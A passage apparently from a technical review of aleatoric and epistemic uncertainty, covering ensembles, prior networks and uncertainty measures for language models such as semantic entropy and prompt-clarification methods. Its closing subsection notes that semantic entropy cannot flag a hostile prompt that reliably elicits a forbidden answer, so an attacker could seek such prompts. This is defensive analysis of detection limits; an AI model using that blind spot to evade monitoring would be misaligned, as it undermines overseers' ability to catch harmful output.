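In practice the informative data are often rare rather than absent. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1. The average mutual information is then the probability that the learner has not yet seen such an example. It is 0.90 bits after 1,000 examples, 0.37 after 10,000 and 0.007 after 50,000. The uncertainty is now reducible by the textbook definition, but a developer who can collect only 1,000 more examples would do much better to look for one at X = 1 than to sample at random.

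Young also analyses a noisy version in which the label at X = 1 differs from J 10% of the time. The mutual information starts at 0.53 bits, and the remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty are aleatoric. One example from X = 1 reduces the mutual information to 0.21 bits on average, and ten reduce it to less than 0.01. Examples from X = 0 still have no effect.

### When more data raise the epistemic term

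More data from the same source can even increase the mutual information. Young derives an identity for the value of a new observation Z when the target is the label Y:

average reduction in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z would give about J to someone who already knew Y. Both are averages given the data collected so far. If the training source carries no information about J, the first term is zero, and since the second can't be negative, the epistemic uncertainty stays the same or rises.

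Young tested this on a curve observed only between −3 and 3, with two hypotheses about how widely it varies outside that range. For a prediction at 4, the mutual information rose from 0.017 bits after two observations to 0.021 after 32. At 8, which is so far from the data that new observations provide almost no information about the curve there, the mutual information was constant to five digits.

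The rise in epistemic uncertainty doesn't mean that the predictions got worse. For an exact Bayesian learner, more data can't increase total uncertainty on average, so the aleatoric part must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic part rose.

In another of Young's examples, all of the uncertainty moves from aleatoric to epistemic. Let J and the target be two independent fair bits, and let a sensor report whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict the target, so the target's 1 bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. After the reading, knowing J would determine the target, so that uncertainty is all epistemic, even though the learner can't predict the target any better than before.

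### Two ways an ensemble can mislead

These calculations use the true mutual information, whereas a deep ensemble estimates it from how much its members disagree. Young proves two results about when that estimate fails.

The first concerns predictors trained on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden bit and a known answer at X = 1. In the noisy version, half the members of a faithful ensemble for a new problem would give the label 1 a probability of 10% and half would give it 90%, so the mutual information would be the correct 0.53 bits. But across all the problems, predicting 50% gives the lowest logarithmic loss, because half of the hidden bits are 1. Successful training therefore leads every member to predict 50%, and their disagreement disappears.

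Young used this approach to train ensembles of eight small networks. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53. The networks made the best available prediction, but the entropy formulas classified almost all of its uncertainty as aleatoric.

An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on one dataset, is closer to the second result. Suppose again that every training input has two coordinates and the second is always zero. Training a linear model fits the first coordinate's weight but leaves the second's at its random starting value. If the starting values have standard deviation α, the members' predictions at an input whose second coordinate is 1 have a variance of α². Two ensembles with different values of α learn the same thing from the data, but the variance is 0.01 when α = 0.1 and 100 when α = 10.

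A Bayesian learner whose prior for the second weight has standard deviation τ would report a variance of τ² there. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Developers choose α to make training work well. Young's general formula covers any linear model with more weights than training examples. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the measured variances with a median error of 1.9%.

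Under the second result, the ensemble can still be used to detect outliers in this linear case. The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian learner does. An absolute threshold would be unreliable, but one set at a percentile of the scores would not depend on α. Under the first result, the disagreement is close to zero everywhere, so it provides no usable ranking.

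Some researchers count the randomness of training as a form of epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) calls random initialisation an "inevitable uncertainty component" of neural networks. On that definition, the ensemble's variance measures real uncertainty. But averaging the predictions of enough networks would remove the variance due to random training without new data, so this variance is no reason to collect more.

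### Several quantities under two names

The blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, collects definitions that contradict each other. For example, Wimmer and colleagues described a learner with two plausible models left, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain plausible. If the term means distance from the training data, the learner's epistemic uncertainty depends on where those data lie.

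Researchers also disagree about whether aleatoric uncertainty includes the error of a badly specified model. This disagreement affects any method that obtains epistemic uncertainty by subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the cause is that researchers want more than two quantities and have only two words. They find "aleatoric" used for at least four:

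- the entropy of the model's prediction after unlimited training data;
- the entropy of the process that produces the training data;
- the entropy of the process that produces the test data;
- the expected entropy of the current model.

These can all differ. If tired annotators label the training digits and careful ones label the test digits, the second is higher than the third. The first depends on the learning method as well as the data.

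"Epistemic" covers another three quantities: the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the mutual information, and the entropy of the model's parameters. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows how much the parameter entropy can differ from the other two.

Suppose one unit is enough to represent the true function, but the network has two. One unit can then contribute a share *c* of the output and the other 1 − *c*. Every value of *c* gives the same function and the same value of the usual penalty on large weights, so no data can determine *c*. Rügamer's theorem implies that, with five inputs, the posterior for *c* has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19 even after unlimited data. All networks drawn from this posterior make the same prediction.

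This uncertainty is epistemic in that it concerns unknown parameters, but no data would reduce it. It is harmless to anyone who needs only the prediction, but Rügamer found that it matters when software uses the weights directly. For example, a method that protects important weights while a network learns a new task can protect the wrong ones. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, though Rügamer expects similar arguments to apply to deeper ones.

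### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. Let *p* be the model's current beliefs about an unknown *z*, and let ℓ(a, z) be the loss from taking action *a* when *z* is the truth. The uncertainty is the average loss that the model expects from the best available action:

h(p) = min over a of the average of ℓ(a, z), with z drawn from p.

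*h* is the variance if the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. Other decisions lead to other measures. Suppose a digit is a 1 with 90% probability and a 7 with 10%, and asking a clerk costs 20p. If a misdelivered letter costs £5, acting on the prediction has an expected cost of 50p, so it is best to ask, and the uncertainty is 20p. If misdelivery costs only £1, it is best to trust the classifier, and the uncertainty is 10p.

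The reducible part is then the average fall in *h* as new data arrive without limit, and the irreducible part is what remains. Calculating either part requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. In Young's example with logarithmic loss, the reducible part is zero under a policy that samples only X = 0 and 1 bit under a policy that includes X = 1. The definition also applies to methods without a second-order distribution, including a single ordinary network.

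The policy stops mattering only if the model can represent the truth, the learner updates exactly by Bayes' theorem, and the data eventually cover the whole input space. The division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is then adequate, but image classifiers rarely meet any of the three conditions.

Even when those conditions hold, mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. For a coin that nobody has tossed, with every bias considered equally likely, the estimate is 0.28 of a total of 1 bit. Unlimited tosses would remove nothing if the coin is in fact fair, and the whole bit if it has two heads. The estimate is right as an average over all the biases but badly wrong for either of these coins.

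Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error for a fair coin and a bell-shaped source, and found that it was large with little data and shrank as data accumulated. They also suggest that, in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, assuming all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

Mutual information can still be useful for choosing which inputs to label. In the same two simulations, it was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This short-run reduction is more relevant here because systems that request labels usually plan only one or a few steps ahead. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, selecting inputs by mutual information produced better training data than selecting them by predictive entropy, even though mutual information tended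 to be the worse estimate of the long-run reduction. They don't claim that this holds generally, and Hofman and colleagues found a synthetic dataset on which total uncertainty worked better.

### Distributional uncertainty as a third kind

Other researchers responded to the lack of categories by adding one. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separated uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test data from both data (aleatoric) and model (epistemic) uncertainty. They called it distributional uncertainty. Their prediction has three layers:

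P(y | x, D) = ∬ p(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ,

where D is the training data, θ the network's parameters and μ a set of class probabilities. The first factor represents data uncertainty, the second distributional uncertainty and the third model uncertainty.

A prior network outputs the middle factor as a Dirichlet distribution. For a clear digit, the distribution should be narrow and centred near certainty in one class. For an ambiguous digit, it should be narrow and centred on equal probabilities, and for an unfamiliar input it should be flat. Malinin and Gales trained the network to output a narrow distribution for ordinary images and a flat one for example outliers. They used a single setting of θ to keep the calculation simple, so in practice the network measures only two of the three kinds of uncertainty.

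The best evidence for the extra category comes from a test with heavy noise. The network had to tell MNIST digits from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Malinin and Gales measured the spread of the Dirichlet distribution by its differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. These are the AUROCs:

| Network and score | No added noise | Heavy noise in training and testing |
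|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Noise made the digits ambiguous, so entropy no longer separated them from unfamiliar characters, but differential entropy still did. This supports the distinction between ambiguity and unfamiliarity. It is weaker evidence for the method, because only the prior network was trained with outliers. In addition, mutual information, one of the two measures that Malinin and Gales propose for distributional uncertainty, did far worse than chance.

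A follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), treats the third category, "distributional uncertainty", as another name for epistemic uncertainty. More recent proposals have divided uncertainty again. Aldomà and colleagues' domain uncertainty resembles the 2018 category. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a finer division of epistemic uncertainty that includes the model's bias.

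Distributional uncertainty and Young's mechanism-reducible uncertainty overlap but are not the same. Malinin and Gales define distributional uncertainty by its cause, a mismatch between training and test data, while Young's definition depends on whether learning the mechanism would reduce the uncertainty. The European 1 is an example of both. But a learner who knows that a curve repeats can predict it confidently far outside the training range, where the mismatch is large but almost no uncertainty remains to be reduced.

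### Reducible by what

The contradiction that Young found disappears if the definition specifies which data count. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce, and accept that its boundary with aleatoric uncertainty then depends on which experiments are available. Young agrees that the definition and the measure coincide if any data may count, but objects that researchers rarely work that way. Many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, and many papers validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows.

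That practice is reasonable when the test images come from the same source as the training images, as in de Jong and colleagues' dataset-size experiment, but the estimate may be wrong for shifted inputs.

"Any data at all" also needs a limit. If it includes a recording of every coin in flight, most of the uncertainty about a coin toss becomes epistemic too. As Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen said, the modeller first has to decide which facts to treat as unknown and which as chance.

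They also gave a practical reason to make that choice carefully: epistemic uncertainty can make errors occur together. Suppose the post office receives 1,000 European envelopes, each with a digit that it considers equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. If the digits are independent of each other, always guessing 1 will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 errors. If all the writers follow one unknown convention, always guessing 1 will produce either 1,000 errors or none. The expected number of errors is 500 in both cases, but in the second case a clerk can prevent all of them by identifying one digit.

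Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend choosing data by estimating how much a realistic amount of it would reduce uncertainty, instead of how much unlimited data would. The post office could compare the expected reduction from 1,000 more American envelopes with that from ten European ones, without deciding whether the remaining uncertainty is irreducible in principle. The estimates still depend on how well the model can simulate labels it has not yet seen, which is hardest for the European envelopes.

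Young offers a statistical test of whether more data from the same source could help. If the source carries no information about the hidden fact, the true mutual information can't fall as the data grow, so the test rejects that assumption when it finds a significant fall. In simulations, it rejected the assumption in all ten runs where it was false and in none of the ten where it was true. The test requires a known list of hypotheses, which a developer has for simulated data but seldom for photographs. A flat result is inconclusive, because the mutual information may be falling too slowly to detect.

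## Language models: ambiguous, unfamiliar and hostile prompts

Unlike a digit classifier, which chooses among ten classes, a language model produces a written reply to a text called the prompt. It generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution.

"Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so entropy over strings mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. A prompt may also have several correct answers, or lack the information needed to determine which one is correct. Ensembles are harder to obtain too. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* that training several large models is prohibitively expensive and that outsiders often have no access to a model's parameters.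 Most researchers therefore work with repeated answers from a single model.

### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, because they change with the random seed. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually ten.
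2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and take the entropy over the groups.

If the probabilities aren't available, each group's share of the answers can replace them. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is

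−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.49 bits.

If all ten answers had different wording, computing entropy over strings instead of meanings would give 3.32 bits. Ten samples can also miss an alternative, since an answer with a 10% probability is absent from all ten about 35% of the time.

Across 30 combinations of open models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over token sequences reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. The step that groups answers by meaning sometimes fails. In one case it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, which raised the entropy although the answers were compatible.

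Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and they exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. If all ten samples repeat the same wrong answer, there is only one group and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten correct answers. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), argues that most current methods likewise measure whether a model's answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

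### Several good answers or a guess

If a model's answers to a prompt split 5, 3 and 2, the prompt could have three good answers or the model could be guessing among three. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that no formula applied to the model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish these cases. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's.

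Two possible true distributions are enough for the proof. If the true distribution is also 50%, 30% and 20%, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only correct answer is the one the model gives 20%, the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same.

Entropy is much more informative about epistemic uncertainty when every question has one correct answer. With three possible meanings, an entropy of 1.49 bits implies that none has a probability above about 51%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.96 bits, whichever is correct. Tomov and colleagues use this to explain why entropy-based methods do well on the usual benchmarks, where most questions have one answer.

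To test the methods on other questions, they estimated true distributions from how often facts occur together in text. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. They report that existing methods did little better than chance at estimating epistemic uncertainty on such questions.

That target is debatable. A model that answers "Elsa" 90% of the time and "Anna" 10% has 0.27 bits of epistemic uncertainty by this definition, even though both answers are correct. A score that fails to measure this gap can still help a user avoid errors.

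*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures that more practical ability. The researchers built 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 rewrote and people checked. In each set, one question has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

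They tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio for four of the methods. The ratio is 0 if a score ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one. Semantic density scores an answer by how much probability the model assigns to answers with similar meanings.

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
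|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy over token sequences | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods got worse when questions had several answers or lacked information, though they remained well above chance. Several correct answers raised the uncertainty estimates, while missing information lowered them. The second effect is more dangerous, because a model that fills the gap with the same assumption each time will appear certain. Grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference, unlike in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the answers were short.

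Combining several uncertainty scores doesn't solve the problem either, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Adding a separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous did help predict errors, even for models already fine-tuned to represent several plausible answers. The classifier's predictions often worked at least as well as the datasets' ambiguity labels.

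### Clarifying the prompt in several ways

Hou and colleagues separate the causes by changing the prompt rather than the model. For "Who is the president of this country?", a second language model writes clarifications such as "'This country' refers to the US." The first model answers each clarified prompt several times. The calculation is the entropy identity with clarifications in place of ensemble members:

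total entropy = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification.

The labels are reversed, however. The mutual information is the aleatoric part, because it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant. The remaining average entropy is treated as epistemic.

Suppose the clarifications name three countries with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model gives a different, consistent answer for each. The answers have an entropy of 1.49 bits, all of it mutual information, and the user should say which country they mean. If the answers instead split 50%, 30% and 20% whichever country is named, the mutual information is zero, and the method attributes the 1.49 bits that remain after clarification to the model's ignorance.

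This last step assumes that an unclear prompt is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The Civil War question is already clear, so the step would classify uncertainty between its two correct answers as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic part doesn't match the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the aleatoric part.

Hou and colleagues tested whether their method could identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer and GPT-4 to write the clarifications. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection with human ambiguity labels, the method's AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. An approximation of an ensemble, made by varying the worked examples in the prompt, reached only 0.536. The method reached 0.898 when it used the dataset's own clarifications, so most of its errors came from GPT-4 failing to produce the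 right ones.

More recent results are weaker. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.607 for the same method on AmbigQA with GPT-4. The difference may be partly due to chance, since an AUROC based on 200 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.04. On AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another when the wording is ambiguous, the method's AUROC was 0.554 with GPT-5.4 mini.

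Lee and colleagues' own method first finds the ambiguous phrases and then clarifies them in every combination. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", both "the man in the suit" and "the bank" have more than one reading. The method divides the total uncertainty among the phrases using Shapley values, which average each phrase's contribution over all the orders in which the phrases could be clarified.

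Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on two phrases together, so that clarifying only one leaves it at 50/50 and clarifying both settles it. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. Crediting each phrase with the uncertainty it removes when clarified last would give 1 bit to each, or 2 in all. The Shapley values are 0.5 bits each, which sum to the correct 1 bit.

This method reached 0.658 on AmbigQA and 0.777 on AmbiEnt. In further tests with GPT-5.4 mini and two Gemini models, it scored between 0.64 and 0.76, while Hou and colleagues' method scored between 0.51 and 0.65. Hou and colleagues' method was slightly ahead in one of these comparisons, at 0.646 to 0.636. All these models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures may not carry over to those.

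Knowing which phrase to clarify also helped slightly. When another language model used the new method's scores to rewrite unclear questions, the entropy of the answers fell by 0.04 on average. When it used Hou and colleagues' scores, the entropy rose slightly.

### Putting earlier answers back into the prompt

Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, ask a model a question, add its answer to the prompt as one possible answer, and ask again. If the question has several correct answers and the model has learned them well, adding one to the prompt should not change their probabilities. A model that is guessing is more likely to repeat the added answer.

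Suppose a model's first answer is equally likely to be A or B. If its second answer is also equally likely to be A or B, regardless of the first, the mutual information between them is zero. If the model repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The entropy of the first answer is 1 bit in both cases, so semantic entropy would not distinguish them.

The mathematical argument assumes that correct answers drawn repeatedly for the same question are independent of one another, so any dependence between the model's answers is an error. Their mutual information is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the model's joint distribution of answers and the true one. This result doesn't contradict Tomov and colleagues' proof, because the test also uses the probabilities after the prompt has changed.

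The score is only a lower bound, so a low value doesn't show that the model is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains scores zero. A high value can also mislead. This can happen if the model tends to copy text from its prompt even when it has learned the answer, or if it treats a second request as a request for another example and so avoids repeating its answer.

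Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a related 2024 test that adds various statements about a subject to the prompt and measures how much they reduce the entropy of the answers. A large reduction suggests that the model had learned little about the subject, because the added text largely determined the answer.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Sampling one model repeatedly can't reveal an error it makes every time, but comparing its answers with another model's might. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the variation in one model's answers and epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric estimates, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was smaller where the first model's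 answers varied more. Models that have learned the same misconception from similar text will still agree.

Another approach estimates what an ensemble would do from a single model. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, regard the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters as impossible to compute in practice for language models. They use the variance of a token's probability *p* instead. If every parameter θ is equally uncertain and independent of the others, this variance is approximately proportional to

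‖∇p‖²,

the squared length of the gradient of *p* with respect to all the parameters. A long gradient means that small changes to the parameters would change the probability a lot. The assumption is crude, since training constrains some parameters much more than others.

They tracked this estimate and two aleatoric ones across the intermediate text that five small models wrote before answering. A classifier trained on the shape of the resulting curves predicted whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem was correct, with AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807. On logic puzzles, it was close to chance for two of the five models. The epistemic estimate alone did slightly worse than either aleatoric estimate, so these results don't suggest it is a better sign of error.

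### Whether agents need the split at all

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty poorly suits agents that can ask questions or search for documents, because these agents can change their input before they answer. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. This uncertainty is irreducible given only the text received so far. It becomes reducible if the agent can ask which country the user means, and irreducible again once the agent decides to ask no more questions.

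They propose studying three other problems:

- **Missing information.** The user may have left out a fact or not made clear what task they want done. The agent has to notice this before it can respond sensibly.
- **Asking for it.** The agent has to choose questions that the user can answer and stop before they become tiresome.
- **Reporting what remains.** The agent can describe the competing answers and what would decide between them, which is more useful to a person than a probability.

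Missing information is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5 recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the modest results with GPT-5.4 mini suggest that the problem persists.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call uncertainty about missing information epistemic, because their definition isn't limited to a model's parameters. Asking the user a question counts as an experiment, as does changing the worked examples or rewording the instructions. The uncertainty due to each is the average fall in entropy when it varies. On this view, Hou and colleagues are wrong to call the effect of an unclear prompt aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, because they also recommend that the user reduce it.

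The proposal also gives an agent a rule for choosing its next question. If the possible release dates for the film split 50%, 30% and 20% by country, asking for the country removes 1.49 bits of uncertainty. Asking which cinema the user prefers removes none if the answer wouldn't change the date. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest nearly the same calculation, so the two sides disagree more about the name than about what an agent should do.

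Both approaches have practical limits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that someone must think of a possible source of uncertainty before measuring it, and that testing every combination of sources soon becomes infeasible. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two traditional terms remain useful during training, especially for choosing which data to label. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program must act on it.

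Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the consequences of a mistake, not just on the number of bits. A wrong release date rarely matters, but a small doubt about a patient's allergy could justify interrupting to ask. Bickford Smith and colleagues' decision-based definition of uncertainty would take these consequences into account.

### Unfamiliar and hostile prompts

The evidence on unfamiliar prompts is mostly indirect. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal features. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy, which needs no such training, did better than the classifier on both familiar and new kinds of question.

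This shows that semantic entropy can still detect errors when the subject changes, but not that it can detect the change itself. The language models were also trained on a vast range of text, so questions that were new to the classifier weren't necessarily new to them. A direct test would compare scores on prompts known to be inside and outside a model's training data, which is difficult when developers don't publish the data.

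Semantic entropy should rise on an unfamiliar prompt if the model invents a different answer each time, but it won't if the model makes the same wrong assumption each time, as seems to happen with questions that lack information. It should also be low on an unfamiliar question that the model can answer by sound reasoning, which is appropriate if the aim is to catch errors.

There is even less evidence on hostile prompts, which are written to make a model err or break its rules. Farquhar and colleagues left out a set of unanswerable questions written to cause mistakes, because they judged that such questions don't cause confabulations in practice. If they are right, the errors these questions do cause are consistent, and semantic entropy would miss them.

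Semantic entropy is zero if a hostile prompt makes a model produce the same forbidden answer ten times, and it is also zero if the model refuses ten times. The score could therefore at best flag attacks that work only some of the time, and an attacker could look for a prompt that works every time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention a measure closer to the problem, the "persuasiveness" of a text, defined as how much it lowers the entropy of answers to questions about many different subjects. A high value could indicate that a passage in the prompt is controlling the output. But an accurate reference document would also lower the entropy, so a high value doesn't imply hostile intent.

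None of the experiments in this section gives an AUROC for separating hostile prompts from ordinary ones, or unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones. The results for ambiguous questions and wrong answers can't be used instead, because a prompt can be hostile without being ambiguous, and unfamiliar without leading to a wrong answer.
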